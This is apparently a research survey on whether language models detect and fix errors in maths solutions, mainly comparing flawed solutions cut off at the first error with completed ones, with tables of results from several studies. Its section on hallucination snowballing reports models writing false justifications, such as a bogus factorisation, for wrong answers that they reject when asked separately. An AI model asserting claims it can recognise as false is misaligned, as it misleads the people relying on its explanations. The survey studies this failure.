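# Stopping at the first error or completing the solution: how each affects whether language models detect and fix mistakes

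## Steps, first errors and the two ways to present a flawed solution

Large language models usually solve a mathematical problem by writing out their working, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. A step is one unit of this working, usually a sentence or line that derives one result. A mistake in one step tends to make later steps wrong too, and researchers have often tested whether models can find and correct such mistakes in their own work or in someone else's. The flawed solution used in a test can end at its first wrong step (a stopped solution) or continue past it to a final answer (a completed solution). Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* that models detected and corrected errors better when the solution stopped at the error.

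### How a language model writes a solution

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and everything written so far. A program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the lengthened text. For a problem x and a solution made of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, the probability of the whole solution is a product of these single choices:

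p(w₁, …, wₙ | x) = p(w₁ | x) × p(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Such models are called autoregressive, and *Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an experimental study of the main alternative, describes them as the dominant paradigm. In the formula, each token depends on all the earlier ones, including any wrong ones, and nothing in the procedure removes a token. Wang, An and colleagues (2026) write in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* that the model therefore cannot itself roll back an early mistake.

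*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) makes an older and stronger version of this claim. It says that autoregressive models "have no mechanism to correct their own errors" and that solutions which go off course soon become unrecoverable. That is too strong as a general statement, because a model can write a wrong line, say that it was wrong, and continue from a corrected value. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, often do this. But the wrong line stays where it was, and everything after it still depends on it. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) is more exact in saying that in left-to-right models "a mistake can only be followed by more text".

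Some language models can change text they have already written, but this is of little use unless they can recognise their errors. Diab built small experimental models that write with cursor movements and can delete tokens. After typing a token twice, they erased it with a probability of 0.85 to 0.87, but they rarely caught a wrong word that looked plausible. Diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds, can in principle change a word in place. According to *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the off-the-shelf versions do not do so reliably, because their usual training gives them no direct signal for telling correct visible tokens from incorrect ones.

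### One problem and two flawed versions

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues released. One problem asks how many clips Natalia sells altogether if she sells 48 in April and half as many in May. Li and colleagues used this problem as an example for GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to follow when turning correct solutions into flawed ones. In their flawed version, the first step miscalculates half of 48.

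| | Step 1: clips sold in May | Step 2: total | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 48 / 2 = 24 | 48 + 24 = 72 | 72 |
| Stopped solution | 48 / 2 = 12 | | none |
| Completed solution | 48 / 2 = 12 | 48 + 12 = 60 | 60 |

The first error is the earliest step that is false or does not follow from what precedes it, which here is step 1. Step 2 of the completed solution is harder to classify. Adding the two months is the right way to reach a total, and 48 plus 12 is 60, but Natalia did not sell 60 clips. The 60 is a carried error, a wrong value correctly derived from an earlier wrong result. Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to produce such errors by using the wrong number in later steps and calculating correctly with it.

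Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) use a parallel pair of terms in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*. A "native error" is a mistake in the step itself, such as a miscalculation. An "accumulation error" is a step that is valid in isolation but rests on at least one incorrect premise. To find accumulation errors, they link each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps from which a reader could verify it, and then follow the links back. Step 2 is an accumulation error because its premise, step 1, is a native error.

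A flawed solution like this one supports several tasks, and results on one do not carry over to the others. Detection means determining whether the solution contains an error. Location means identifying the step where the first error occurs, here step 1. Correction means producing the right solution and answer, here 72. Li and colleagues scored each task by the share of cases in which the model's verdict, step number or final answer matched the key. A model can therefore succeed at correction by solving the problem afresh, without finding the faulty step.

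A model that calls every solution flawed will detect every error but be useless. Measuring detection fairly therefore requires both the hit rate (the share of flawed solutions that the model calls flawed) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound solutions that it calls flawed). Some tests combine detection and location in a single response. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires a model to give the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. It numbers steps from zero, so the right response for Natalia's solution would be 0.

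### Labelling prefixes instead of steps

A prefix is the part of a solution from its beginning up to a given step. The stopped solution is therefore a prefix of the completed one. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, a paper on training models to score solutions step by step, use prefixes to say exactly what it means for a solution to have gone wrong. Write y(t) for the label of the prefix that ends at step t. The label is 0 if no step up to that point contains a logical error and 1 if at least one does. Since adding a step cannot take an error out of the text before it,

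y(t + 1) ≥ y(t).

Once the label reaches 1, it stays 1. The label of a whole solution with T steps is the largest of its prefix labels, y(T) = max{y(1), …, y(T)}, so a single bad step makes the solution flawed. The first error is the step at which the label first becomes 1.

Natalia's solution has an error in its first step, so its labels are 1 and 1. In a longer example from Jia and colleagues, where the labels change partway through, the problem asks in how many ways 14 debate delegates from three countries can sit in a row if each country's delegates sit together. Steps 1 and 2 count the arrangements correctly. Step 3 multiplies 6 by 518,400 and gets 3,104,400, when the product is 3,110,400. Step 4 only repeats the wrong figure as the answer, so the labels are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The scoring model they trained gave the four prefixes error probabilities of 0.14, 0.07, 0.99 and 0.99. The inequality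 applies only to the true labels, so the model's estimates can fall slightly, as they do from the first prefix to the second.

The stopped and completed versions of a solution have the same label, which makes them useful to compare. In both versions of Natalia's solution, the correct verdict is "flawed", the correct location is step 1, and the correct repair leads to 72. Any difference in a model's performance between the two must therefore come from how it handles the extra text.

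Step 2 is hard to label by itself because an error can mean either an invalid inference or a false statement, and after a first error a step can be one without being the other. "48 + 12 = 60" follows from the line before it, but 60 is not the number of clips Natalia sold. Jia and colleagues therefore call the correctness of later steps "ill-defined". Zheng and colleagues make the same point with a solution that finds x = 2 instead of x = 3, after which the algebra may obey every rule and still use the wrong number.

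People who build test sets can decide by convention whether a step that follows an error is also wrong, and their conventions differ. *AudioProcessBench (2026)*, a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as correct if it merely restates earlier reasoning, and as incorrect if it uses the earlier mistake as a premise to advance the argument. The arithmetic in Natalia's step 2 is correct, but the step would be incorrect under this rule and an accumulation error under Mukherjee and colleagues' scheme.

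Labelling prefixes avoids the dispute, but the labels don't distinguish a carried error from a new one. If step 2 had read "48 + 12 = 50", the solution would contain two independent slips and its labels would still be 1 and 1. The prefix ending at a later step is also labelled 1, even if that step doesn't use the wrong number.

The inequality also assumes that the writer never retracts a claim. Suppose that, after writing 12, the model adds that half of 48 is really 24 and goes on to 72. The argument is now correct, but the text still contains a false line, so a label on the text would stay at 1. Jia and colleagues restrict their main analysis to solutions without retractions and sketch an extension in an appendix. They treat the reasoning as a graph, with results as points and inferences as arrows between them. When the writer withdraws a claim, they remove it from the graph, and the label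 applies only to the derivation that is still active. The label can then return to 0, because the earlier graph is no longer part of the later one. This extension is a proposal, and Jia and colleagues trained their scoring model only on solutions without retractions. It matters most for reasoning models, which often write false starts and later abandon them.

### Reading an error and continuing from one

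People often conflate two questions about flawed solutions. The first is how a judging model assesses a solution it is given. The second is how a solving model continues a solution it is writing after an error, whether it made the error itself or an experimenter inserted it.

Researchers have long separated generating solutions from checking them. Cobbe and colleagues trained one network to write 100 candidate solutions to each problem and another to estimate the probability that each was correct, without ever having to continue a solution itself. The highest-ranked candidate could then serve as the answer.

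In the Natalia problem, a judging model receives the problem and the line "48 / 2 = 12", perhaps with the second line as well, and must report whether there is an error. A solving model is given "48 / 2 = 12" as the start of its own answer and must write the next line. It may continue with "48 + 12 = 60", or it may retract the 12. The completed solution that a judging model might read is therefore only one possible outcome for the solving model, the one in which it leaves the error uncorrected.

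A language model that can detect mistakes in its finished solution may still not correct them as it writes. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) conjectures that this is because training text contains few examples of an error followed immediately by its correction.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured the gap directly by putting the same error in two places. In the "external" condition the error stood in the user's message, and the model replied to it. In the "internal" condition the error stood in the model's own unfinished answer, and the model continued from there. The simplest illustration is the sum 1 + 1 with the answer 3. When the wrong answer came from the user, the model objected and gave 2. When the wrong answer stood in its own reply, the model ended the reply without comment. Tsui defined a "blind spot" as

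1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message),

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still arrived at the right final answer. A model that recovers in 80 of 100 external cases and in 28 of the same 100 internal ones has a blind spot of 65%. Across 14 open-source models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%.

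That figure is strong evidence that the two positions differ, but weaker evidence of how often models overlook their own mistakes, because the errors were inserted and many were easy to spot. When Tsui instead took errors that models had really made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of whose error it is from the effect of starting a new turn, because the model gets a new turn only when the error is in the user's message.

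Some systems combine the two roles. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, let an ordinary model write while separate software checks its equations one by one. When an equation fails, the software keeps the faulty step, discards everything after it, and adds a short note beginning with "Wait" which points out that the two sides disagree. The software thus detects and locates the error, and the model tries to correct it by continuing from the note, with its own solution cut off at the error. The software tests each equation without reference to the problem or to earlier lines, so it can miss an error when a valid calculation, such as "48 + 12 = 60", rests on a mistaken premise.

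## The 2024 experiment that compared stopped and completed solutions

Li and colleagues mainly tested how well language models mark solutions rather than write them, and the comparison of stopped and completed solutions was a small addition. They concluded that stopping at the error helps models detect and correct it, and that continuing past it "may confuse LLMs". Their figures support the narrower conclusion that two weaker models flagged far more flawed solutions when the text ended at the error, while the strongest model's results barely changed and some scores fell.

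### How GPT-4 made the flawed solutions

The experiment used correct solutions to problems from two collections, GSM8K and MathQA. GSM8K includes its own solutions. MathQA contains multiple-choice problems at roughly the level of the GRE, an American admissions test, but its solutions are unreliable, so Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write new ones.

GPT-4 then turned each correct solution into a flawed one. It was instructed to pick a step at random, insert one error of a given type, carry the wrong result through every later step that used it, and ensure that the final answer changed. The resulting dataset, EIC-Math, has 1,800 flawed solutions, with 100 from each collection for each of nine error types.

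Li and colleagues illustrate eight of the nine types with one problem. Tony lives 4 miles from a store, walks there at 2 miles an hour at weekends and runs there at 10 miles an hour on weekdays. He goes on a Sunday, a Tuesday and a Thursday, and the problem asks for his average time in minutes. The correct solution has six steps: 4 / 2 = 2 hours on Sunday, 2 × 60 = 120 minutes, 4 / 10 = 0.4 hours on each weekday, 0.4 × 60 = 24 minutes, 120 + 24 + 24 = 168 minutes in total, and 168 / 3 = 56 minutes on average.

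| Error type | What GPT-4 had to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Only the result of a step | 168 / 3 = 55 |
| Counting | A count, such as a number of days | 168 / 2 = 84, counting three days as two |
| Context value | A number taken from the problem | 4 / 20 = 0.2, with 20 miles an hour for 10 |
| Contradictory step | A number taken from an earlier step | 140 + 24 + 24 = 188, with 140 for 120 |
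| Unit conversion | A conversion factor | 2 × 50 = 100, with 50 minutes to the hour |
| Operator | One arithmetic sign | 168 + 3 = 171 |
| Formula confusion | The formula | Perimeter for area, in a problem about painting a room |
| Hallucination | An invented fact, added to a step | 20 extra minutes for traffic |
| Missing step | A necessary step, left out | 2 + 24 + 24 = 50, adding hours to minutes |

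Human evaluators checked 180 of the 1,800 cases, ten per type from each collection. Two evaluators had to agree that a case contained a single error of the right type and that the labelled step was the first wrong one, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted 92.5% of the cases. A wrong step label does more harm in a stopped solution than in a completed one, because the solution is then cut off at the wrong step.

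GPT-4 was also one of the models tested, which might have given it an advantage on errors it had written itself. To check, Li and colleagues had GLM-4 write another 300 flawed solutions with three of the error types. GPT-4 averaged 0.70 on GLM-4's errors and 0.68 on its own, so it showed no sign of an advantage.

### The tasks, the prompts and the cut

The main study has four tasks: detection, location, correction and naming the type of error. Li and colleagues compared stopped and completed solutions only on detection and correction. Location would have been a poor basis for comparison, since the first error in a stopped solution is always in its last step.

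Li and colleagues wrote three prompts for detection. One asks only for a yes or no, another also asks for an explanation, and the last tells the model it is a teacher marking the homework of a very weak student. The wording affected how readily models called a solution wrong. In a side test on completed solutions, half of them flawed and half sound, the researchers scored models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that here rises when a model accepts sound solutions and falls when it accepts flawed ones. A model that called every solution sound would score 0.667. On GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 0.672 with the yes-or-no prompt and 0.875 when it also had to explain its verdict.

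In the correction prompt, the model must first say whether the solution is correct, then give a corrected solution, a corrected answer and an explanation. If it judges the solution correct, it must write "none" in place of a corrected answer. A model that accepts a flawed solution therefore fails at correction, even if it could have solved the problem.

In the comparison, Li and colleagues cut short the solution that the judging model read, rather than telling any model to stop reading or writing at an error. Tony's unit conversion error is in step 2, so the stopped version ends at "2 × 50 = 100", while the completed version continues to an average of 49.3 minutes.

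Some solutions have almost nothing to cut after the error. Tony's calculation, counting and operator errors are all in step 6 of 6, so stopping there removes at most the separate line that states the final answer. If GPT-4 was equally likely to put the error in any step, the error would be in the last step of half of all two-step solutions and a sixth of all six-step solutions. Li and colleagues do not report the actual share. These cases make any effect of the later steps look smaller in the averages.

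### The results

The experiment covered eight models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GLM-4 and Google's Gemini Pro are closed models, available only through their developers' services. The other four are Meta's open model LLaMA-2 and MetaMath, a version of LLaMA-2 with extra training on mathematics, each with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The larger MetaMath model scored zero throughout, so the table omits it. Each cell below gives the score on completed solutions, then on stopped ones. Every solution was flawed, so the detection score is the hit rate.

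| Model | GSM8K detection | GSM8K correction | MathQA detection | MathQA correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.547 → 0.827 | 0.169 → 0.189 | 0.493 → 0.711 | 0.141 → 0.163 |
| GPT-4 | 0.930 → 0.933 | 0.883 → 0.886 | 0.917 → 0.893 | 0.810 → 0.810 |
| GLM-4 | 0.849 → 0.867 | 0.804 → 0.787 | 0.772 → 0.756 | 0.574 → 0.532 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.217 → 0.753 | 0.248 → 0.483 | 0.197 → 0.687 | 0.200 → 0.382 |
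| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.538 → 0.491 | 0.067 → 0.008 | 0.536 → 0.407 | 0.039 → 0.008 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.166 → 0.616 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.219 → 0.372 | 0.000 → 0.038 |
| MetaMath-7B | 0.002 → 0.084 | 0.000 → 0.002 | 0.002 → 0.043 | 0.000 → 0.000 |

Li and colleagues based their conclusion on the closed models' GSM8K scores. The four models' average detection score rose from 0.64 on completed solutions to 0.85 on stopped ones, but nearly all of the rise came from GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. With stopped solutions, GPT-4 detected three more errors and corrected two more in 900 GSM8K cases, but it detected fewer errors on MathQA. GLM-4 corrected fewer stopped solutions than completed ones in both collections, and LLaMA-2-7B did worse on stopped solutions at both detection and correction in both collections.

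GPT-4 had little room to improve on GSM8K, so its flat scores there are weak evidence that the later steps made no difference. GLM-4's correction score on MathQA is more informative because it had plenty of room to rise from 0.574, but it fell. The drops for GPT-4 and GLM-4 are only two to four points, though, and Li and colleagues give no margins of error, so it is safer to say that stopping did not clearly help these two models than that it harmed them.

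The gains for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro are too large to be due to chance, and they appear for every type of error. On GSM8K, Gemini Pro detected 17% of context value errors in completed solutions and 98% in stopped ones. Its detection rate for calculation errors, the hardest type for models overall, rose from 6% to 38%. GPT-4 also had room to improve on calculation errors, but its results were mixed. When solutions were stopped, its detection rate rose from 61% to 69% on GSM8K and fell from 66% to 64% on MathQA.

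### More flags, few more right answers

The correction task measures how often each model called the solution flawed and how often it reached the right answer. Li and colleagues' charts show only the right-answer rates. Their appendix also reports the flagging rates for each error type, and averaging those gives the following results for GSM8K, again with completed solutions before stopped ones.

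| Model | Flagged as flawed | Right answer | Right answers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34% → 63% | 17% → 19% | 50 → 30 |
| GPT-4 | 93% → 94% | 88% → 89% | 95 → 94 |
| GLM-4 | 88% → 94% | 80% → 79% | 91 → 84 |
| Gemini Pro | 28% → 63% | 25% → 48% | 89 → 77 |

On both GSM8K and MathQA, all four models flagged more solutions when the text stopped at the error, but reached the right answer in a smaller share of the cases they flagged. The contrast was greatest for GPT-3.5, which flagged 29 more of every 100 GSM8K solutions when they stopped at the error but corrected only 2 more.

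One possible reason is that the additional flags were on harder problems, where a model might detect the mistake but fail to fix it. Another is that the models called some stopped solutions wrong without finding the error, perhaps because the solutions had no ending. Li and colleagues did not test the models on correct but unfinished solutions, so their figures cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

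Gemini Pro gained the most from stopping. Li and colleagues also tried a correction prompt that included the type of error, which revealed that the solution contained one. With no worked examples in the prompt, this raised Gemini Pro's correction score on completed GSM8K solutions from 0.117 to 0.844, above the 0.774 it scored when solving the problems by itself. These solutions still included the later steps, so those steps did not prevent Gemini Pro from repairing a solution once the prompt revealed an error. If they did any harm, it was by making the model less likely to flag an error when the prompt didn't reveal one.

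### A doubt about the correction baseline

It is not certain that the stopped and completed correction scores come from the same prompt. Li and colleagues present the completed scores as zero-shot, which means that the prompt contains no worked examples. Elsewhere in the paper, the same scores for the four closed models appear as few-shot, with two worked examples in the prompt, beside a different set of zero-shot scores. They do not state which prompt they used for the stopped solutions. These are the scores on GSM8K:

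| Model | Completed, zero-shot | Completed, few-shot | Stopped, prompt not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.296 | 0.169 | 0.189 |
| GPT-4 | 0.901 | 0.883 | 0.886 |
| GLM-4 | 0.853 | 0.804 | 0.787 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.117 | 0.248 | 0.483 |

If the stopped solutions were tested with the few-shot prompt, the published comparison uses the right baseline. If they were tested with the zero-shot prompt, the right baseline is the first column, and stopping lowered the correction scores of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GLM-4. Those three models would also score lower on MathQA, where GPT-3.5 would fall from 0.274 to 0.163. Only Gemini Pro improves whichever prompt was used, so it is the only model that securely supports the claim that stopping helps correction.

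The number of right answers per flag falls for all four models in both collections, whichever completed scores serve as the baseline.

### Solving a problem and correcting a solution to it

Li and colleagues also gave the models the same problems with no solution attached. GPT-3.5 solved 78% of the GSM8K problems but corrected under 20% of the flawed solutions to those problems, whether they stopped at the first error or were completed. The zero-shot figure for completed solutions is higher, at 30%. On MathQA, GPT-3.5 solved 74% of the problems and corrected about 15% of the flawed solutions. The gap between solving and correcting was much smaller for GPT-4, which solved 95% of the GSM8K problems and corrected 88% of the flawed solutions.

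Li and colleagues note that their prompts did not ask the model to continue from the incorrect steps when repairing a solution. GPT-3.5 could have scored close to 78% by solving the problems from scratch, provided that it first labeled the solution as flawed.

That condition explains most of GPT-3.5's failures on completed solutions, since it accepted 66 in every 100, but far fewer of its failures on stopped ones. It flagged 63 in every 100 stopped solutions and got 19 of those right, whereas at its usual success rate it would have solved about 49 of the 63 from scratch. Most of the problem therefore remained without the continuation, which suggests that the wrong step itself, or the form of the task, caused many of the failures. Research on misleading context may explain how a wrong step could do this.

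The form of the task clearly affects some models' scores. The two MetaMath models solved 92% and 93% of the GSM8K problems but corrected practically none of the flawed solutions. Li and colleagues say that such models can only provide answers, not identify or correct errors. We therefore can't tell from their near-zero correction scores whether later steps are confusing. LLaMA-2-7B's correction scores are also hard to interpret, because it solved only 13% of the problems unaided.

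According to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models struggle to locate the first error in a student's solution even when the prompt includes a reference solution. One difficulty is that the two solutions may not match step by step. In one example, the student takes six steps and the reference takes three, and they share no intermediate values until the student's fourth step.

### Solution length and the position of the error

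Li and colleagues ran two further checks that are relevant to whether later text confuses models, although they did not design them for that purpose. Both checks tested only calculation errors in completed solutions.

The experiment tested the effect of length using solutions of two to nine steps, with 50 cases at each length. It found no significant effect on detection or correction. GPT-4's hit rate on GSM8K was 62% for two-step solutions, 42% for four-step solutions and 78% for nine-step solutions, with no steady trend. Longer solutions contain more text before the error as well as after it, so this test gives little evidence about the effect of the later steps alone.

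A more informative check varied the position of the error. Li and colleagues took eight-step problems and made 50 flawed solutions for each of the eight possible error positions. The number of steps after the error ranged from seven, when it was in step 1, to none, when it was in step 8. If the steps after the error confused the models, their scores should rise as the error moves towards the end.

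Scores did not generally rise when the error came in a later step. Li and colleagues reported no significant effect of position, and detection on GSM8K is close to flat for most models. GPT-4's correction score on GSM8K fell from 0.64 for errors in step 1 to 0.26 for errors in step 8. With 50 cases at each position, a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance, but the scores in between go up and down. On MathQA, GPT-4's score fell only from 0.64 to 0.58. GPT-3.5's correction score on GSM8K did rise, from 1 case in 50 to 6 in 50.

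These results count against the idea that the steps after an error generally make it harder to handle. They do not refute it, because an error in step 8 follows seven sound steps, which might make a model more trusting. The solution also still has a final answer, which a stopped solution normally lacks. That difference may explain why GPT-3.5's hit rate rose so much in the main comparison but only from 42% at step 1 to 48% at step 8 here.

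### Where a solution with a missing step stops

The meaning of "stopping at the error" is clear when a step contains a wrong number, but less clear when a step is missing. GPT-4 could create the second kind of error by deleting the first, a middle or the last step of a correct solution.

When the experiment deleted a middle step, the mistake usually became visible in a later line. In the problem about Tony, the solution skips converting 2 hours to 120 minutes and then adds 2 + 24 + 24. The label marks that addition as the wrong step, so the stopped version ends with a plainly false line.

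Deleting the last step gives a different result. Suppose Tony's solution omits the final division by 3. The completed version then wrongly gives the total of 168 minutes as the average. The remaining five steps are all correct, so a stopped version that ends there without a final answer is unfinished but not wrong. A model that calls it flawed is mistaken by the definition of a first error used here, yet the scoring would count that verdict as a success.

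Li and colleagues do not say where they cut these solutions or how many had lost their last step. The hit rates for missing steps on GSM8K rose from 41% to 68% for GPT-3.5 and from 18% to 67% for Gemini Pro, and some of that rise could come from solutions that were correct but unfinished. The effect on the overall result is small, because missing steps make up a ninth of the cases and both models' hit rates also rose for the other eight error types.

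### Evidence from newer models

The models in this experiment date from 2023 and early 2024, and developers have since replaced all of them with much stronger ones. No published study appears to repeat the comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. Elimelech and colleagues cut solutions off at a failed step, but always with a note pointing out the mistake, so their method does not isolate the effect of the cut.

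*mmJEE-Eval* (Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2025) reused the experiment's detection and correction tasks but did not test stopped solutions. It applied the tasks to models' own wrong solutions to problems from JEE Advanced, the entrance examination for India's leading engineering institutes. Six models detected an error in 53% of these solutions on average. OpenAI's GPT-5 detected 22% of its own errors and corrected 21%. When it had to detect the error and then correct it in the same conversation, it succeeded in 5% of cases. Yet it solved 84% of the problems at the first attempt, and it scored 100% when one correct attempt out of three was enough. Even a strong model of 2025 was therefore much better at solving problems than at correcting its mistakes, although the correction tasks used only problems it had already got wrong once.

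The closest thing to a newer test provides evidence against Li and colleagues' conclusion. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to difficult physics questions from three leading models of 2026. Of these, 130 were sound, and the errors in the rest were ones the models had actually made. Eight models, ranging from the small Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5, judged the solutions. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the solutions. In one condition, the judges read the whole solution. In another, they read the solution up to each step in turn, with later steps hidden, and decided whether the newest step introduced an error.

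Hiding the later steps made the judging models slightly worse. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the hit rate and to the share of sound solutions accepted, was 0.637 with whole solutions and 0.614 with prefixes. Guessing would score 0.5. The models named the exact step of the first error in 26% of flawed solutions when they saw whole solutions and in 20% with prefixes.

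Yeadon and colleagues warn that this experiment, which did not repeat the 2024 one, does not isolate the effect of hiding the ending. A model judging prefixes had to give a verdict at every step, and one false alarm was enough to flag a sound solution. The prompt also told the model to assume that someone had already checked the earlier steps. Either change could have lowered the scores even if hiding the ending had no effect.

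## The case for stopping: wrong text misleads the model that reads it

Li and colleagues suggested that the steps after an error confuse models, but they did not test how. Other research offers plausible mechanisms and strong evidence that wrong text in a model's context (everything it reads before it writes) makes its answers worse. In one experiment, a reasoning model's score on hard competition problems fell from 52% to 18% when the prompt included a wrong solution. But this research supports stopping only indirectly, because it compares wrong text with correct text or with none, and a solution that stops at its first error still contains wrong text.

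### Support, anchoring and imitation

Later steps could make an error look better supported. Suppose step 1 of an eight-step solution produces a wrong number, and the other seven steps use it without further mistakes. A judging model that compares each line with the lines before it will find one bad step and seven good ones. If it forms an overall impression instead of rejecting the solution at the first bad step, the seven good steps count in the solution's favour. Repetition may add to this effect, because each later step that uses the wrong number repeats it. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) argues that a false premise, or a wrong answer given several times, strengthens the association between the context and the wrong output.

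The final answer could also act as an anchor. In psychology, anchoring means that people shift their judgements towards information they have already seen, often a number, even after they learn that it is wrong. Only the completed version of Natalia's solution gives a final answer, 60. A judging model that has read it may be less likely to reach 72 by itself, or more likely to accept a calculation that leads to 60.

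Finally, a model could imitate the mistakes. Because language models continue the text in front of them, they can pick up a new task from a few worked examples in a prompt. In the same way, a context full of mistakes may lead a model to make more. A completed solution usually has more wrong lines than a stopped one, so it gives the model more mistakes to imitate.

If support or imitation causes the harm, it should grow with the number of steps after the error. If anchoring causes it, most of the harm should come from the final answer, however many steps come before it. The position check in the 2024 experiment fits anchoring better, because every solution kept its final answer and later errors, which have fewer steps after them, were not generally easier to handle. But the same pattern would appear if models treated a missing answer as a fault.

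### False explanations for a wrong answer

Early evidence came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, a study of how models justify wrong answers. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote 500 yes-or-no questions of each of three kinds: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. The right answer was always yes for the prime numbers and always no for the other two. A model that answered wrongly would therefore have to justify its answer with a specific falsehood, such as a factorisation that does not work or a flight that is not on the list.

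ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, got 60% of the questions wrong, and GPT-4 got 83% wrong. Both nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and explained afterwards. For instance, GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime, then explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677. The product is actually 9,685. But when the researchers asked separately whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 said no.

To find out how common this was, Zhang and colleagues extracted the false claims from the explanations and asked the same model about them in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The researchers called the effect "hallucination snowballing". They thought the models had to commit to an answer in a single token, before doing any of the work, and then produced an explanation consistent with it.

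Asking the models to think step by step before answering reduced the error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4, but the underlying problem remained. In 55 of the 58 cases where GPT-4 still went wrong, it rejected its false claim when asked about it separately. In one of ChatGPT's step-by-step answers, a step listed three flights out of a city that had only two, and the next step chose the flight that did not exist.

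This is good evidence that a wrong statement can lead a model to write further falsehoods that it could have recognised. It is weaker evidence about reading a flawed solution, because in most of these cases the wrong answer came before the bad reasoning, whereas in a completed solution it comes after. The 67% and 87% also cover only false claims, and Zhang and colleagues did not report how often the models rejected true ones. A model inclined to say no to questions such as "Is 10733 divisible by 3?" would score well because the numbers they used were all prime.

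### Earlier mistakes as examples to follow

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested imitation more directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by changing the record of a model's own earlier answers. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each word a number. At each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. If "apple" is worth 5, "cherry" 7 and "grape" −4, the correct replies to those three words are 5, 12 and 8.

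The researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with a history in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a reply as correct if it made the right change to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the history gave a total of 15 after "cherry" and the next word, "grape", was worth −4, a reply of 11 would be correct. Errors carried over from earlier totals therefore did not lower the score, so any drop meant the model was making new mistakes.

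Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of wrong totals in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues called "self-conditioning". With an entirely correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones had declined because the conversation was long. But errors in the history lowered the accuracy of even the largest models.

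Reasoning did solve the problem, at least for the models tested. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even when every earlier total was wrong. The researchers suggest two reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing the task, which may weaken its tendency to continue the pattern in front of it. Second, the history left out the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their new reasoning. Ordinary step-by-step prompting was not enough, since Gemma 3 models that wrote out their working still did worse after a history of errors.

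Sinha and colleagues tried two remedies for the other models. Telling a model to recheck its previous total at every turn gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up context. Showing it only the most recent turns worked better, which supports the view that removing errors from sight can help. Unlike stopping a solution at its first error, however, this method removes the oldest text rather than the newest.

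It is also unclear how far imitation applies to a completed solution. The injected history was a list of wrong replies, each of which could serve as an example of getting the task wrong. The later steps of a completed solution may contain only errors carried forward from an earlier step, as in Natalia's case, and a model that imitated those steps would calculate correctly. Imitation is more plausible for solutions with several independent mistakes than for Li and colleagues' solutions.

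### Complete wrong drafts

The research closest to the 2024 experiment is *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. The researchers compared each model's score when it worked alone with its score when the prompt also contained one or two complete but wrong solutions, which they called drafts. Strong open models had written the drafts, and the researchers kept only the final write-up, without the hidden reasoning.

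The model was prompted to check the draft step by step, stop checking at the first fatal error, give a verdict and then write a correct solution. The same model therefore judged the draft and solved the problem. Everything after the error remained in the context, even though the model was told to stop checking there.

Cheng and colleagues used only problems that the strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. This left 10 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and each model answered each problem 16 times. A single wrong draft lowered the score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 51.9% to 17.5%. Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on the mathematics tasks, and often more on other tasks. The score of Nvidia's Nemotron-32B fell from 67% to 33% on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

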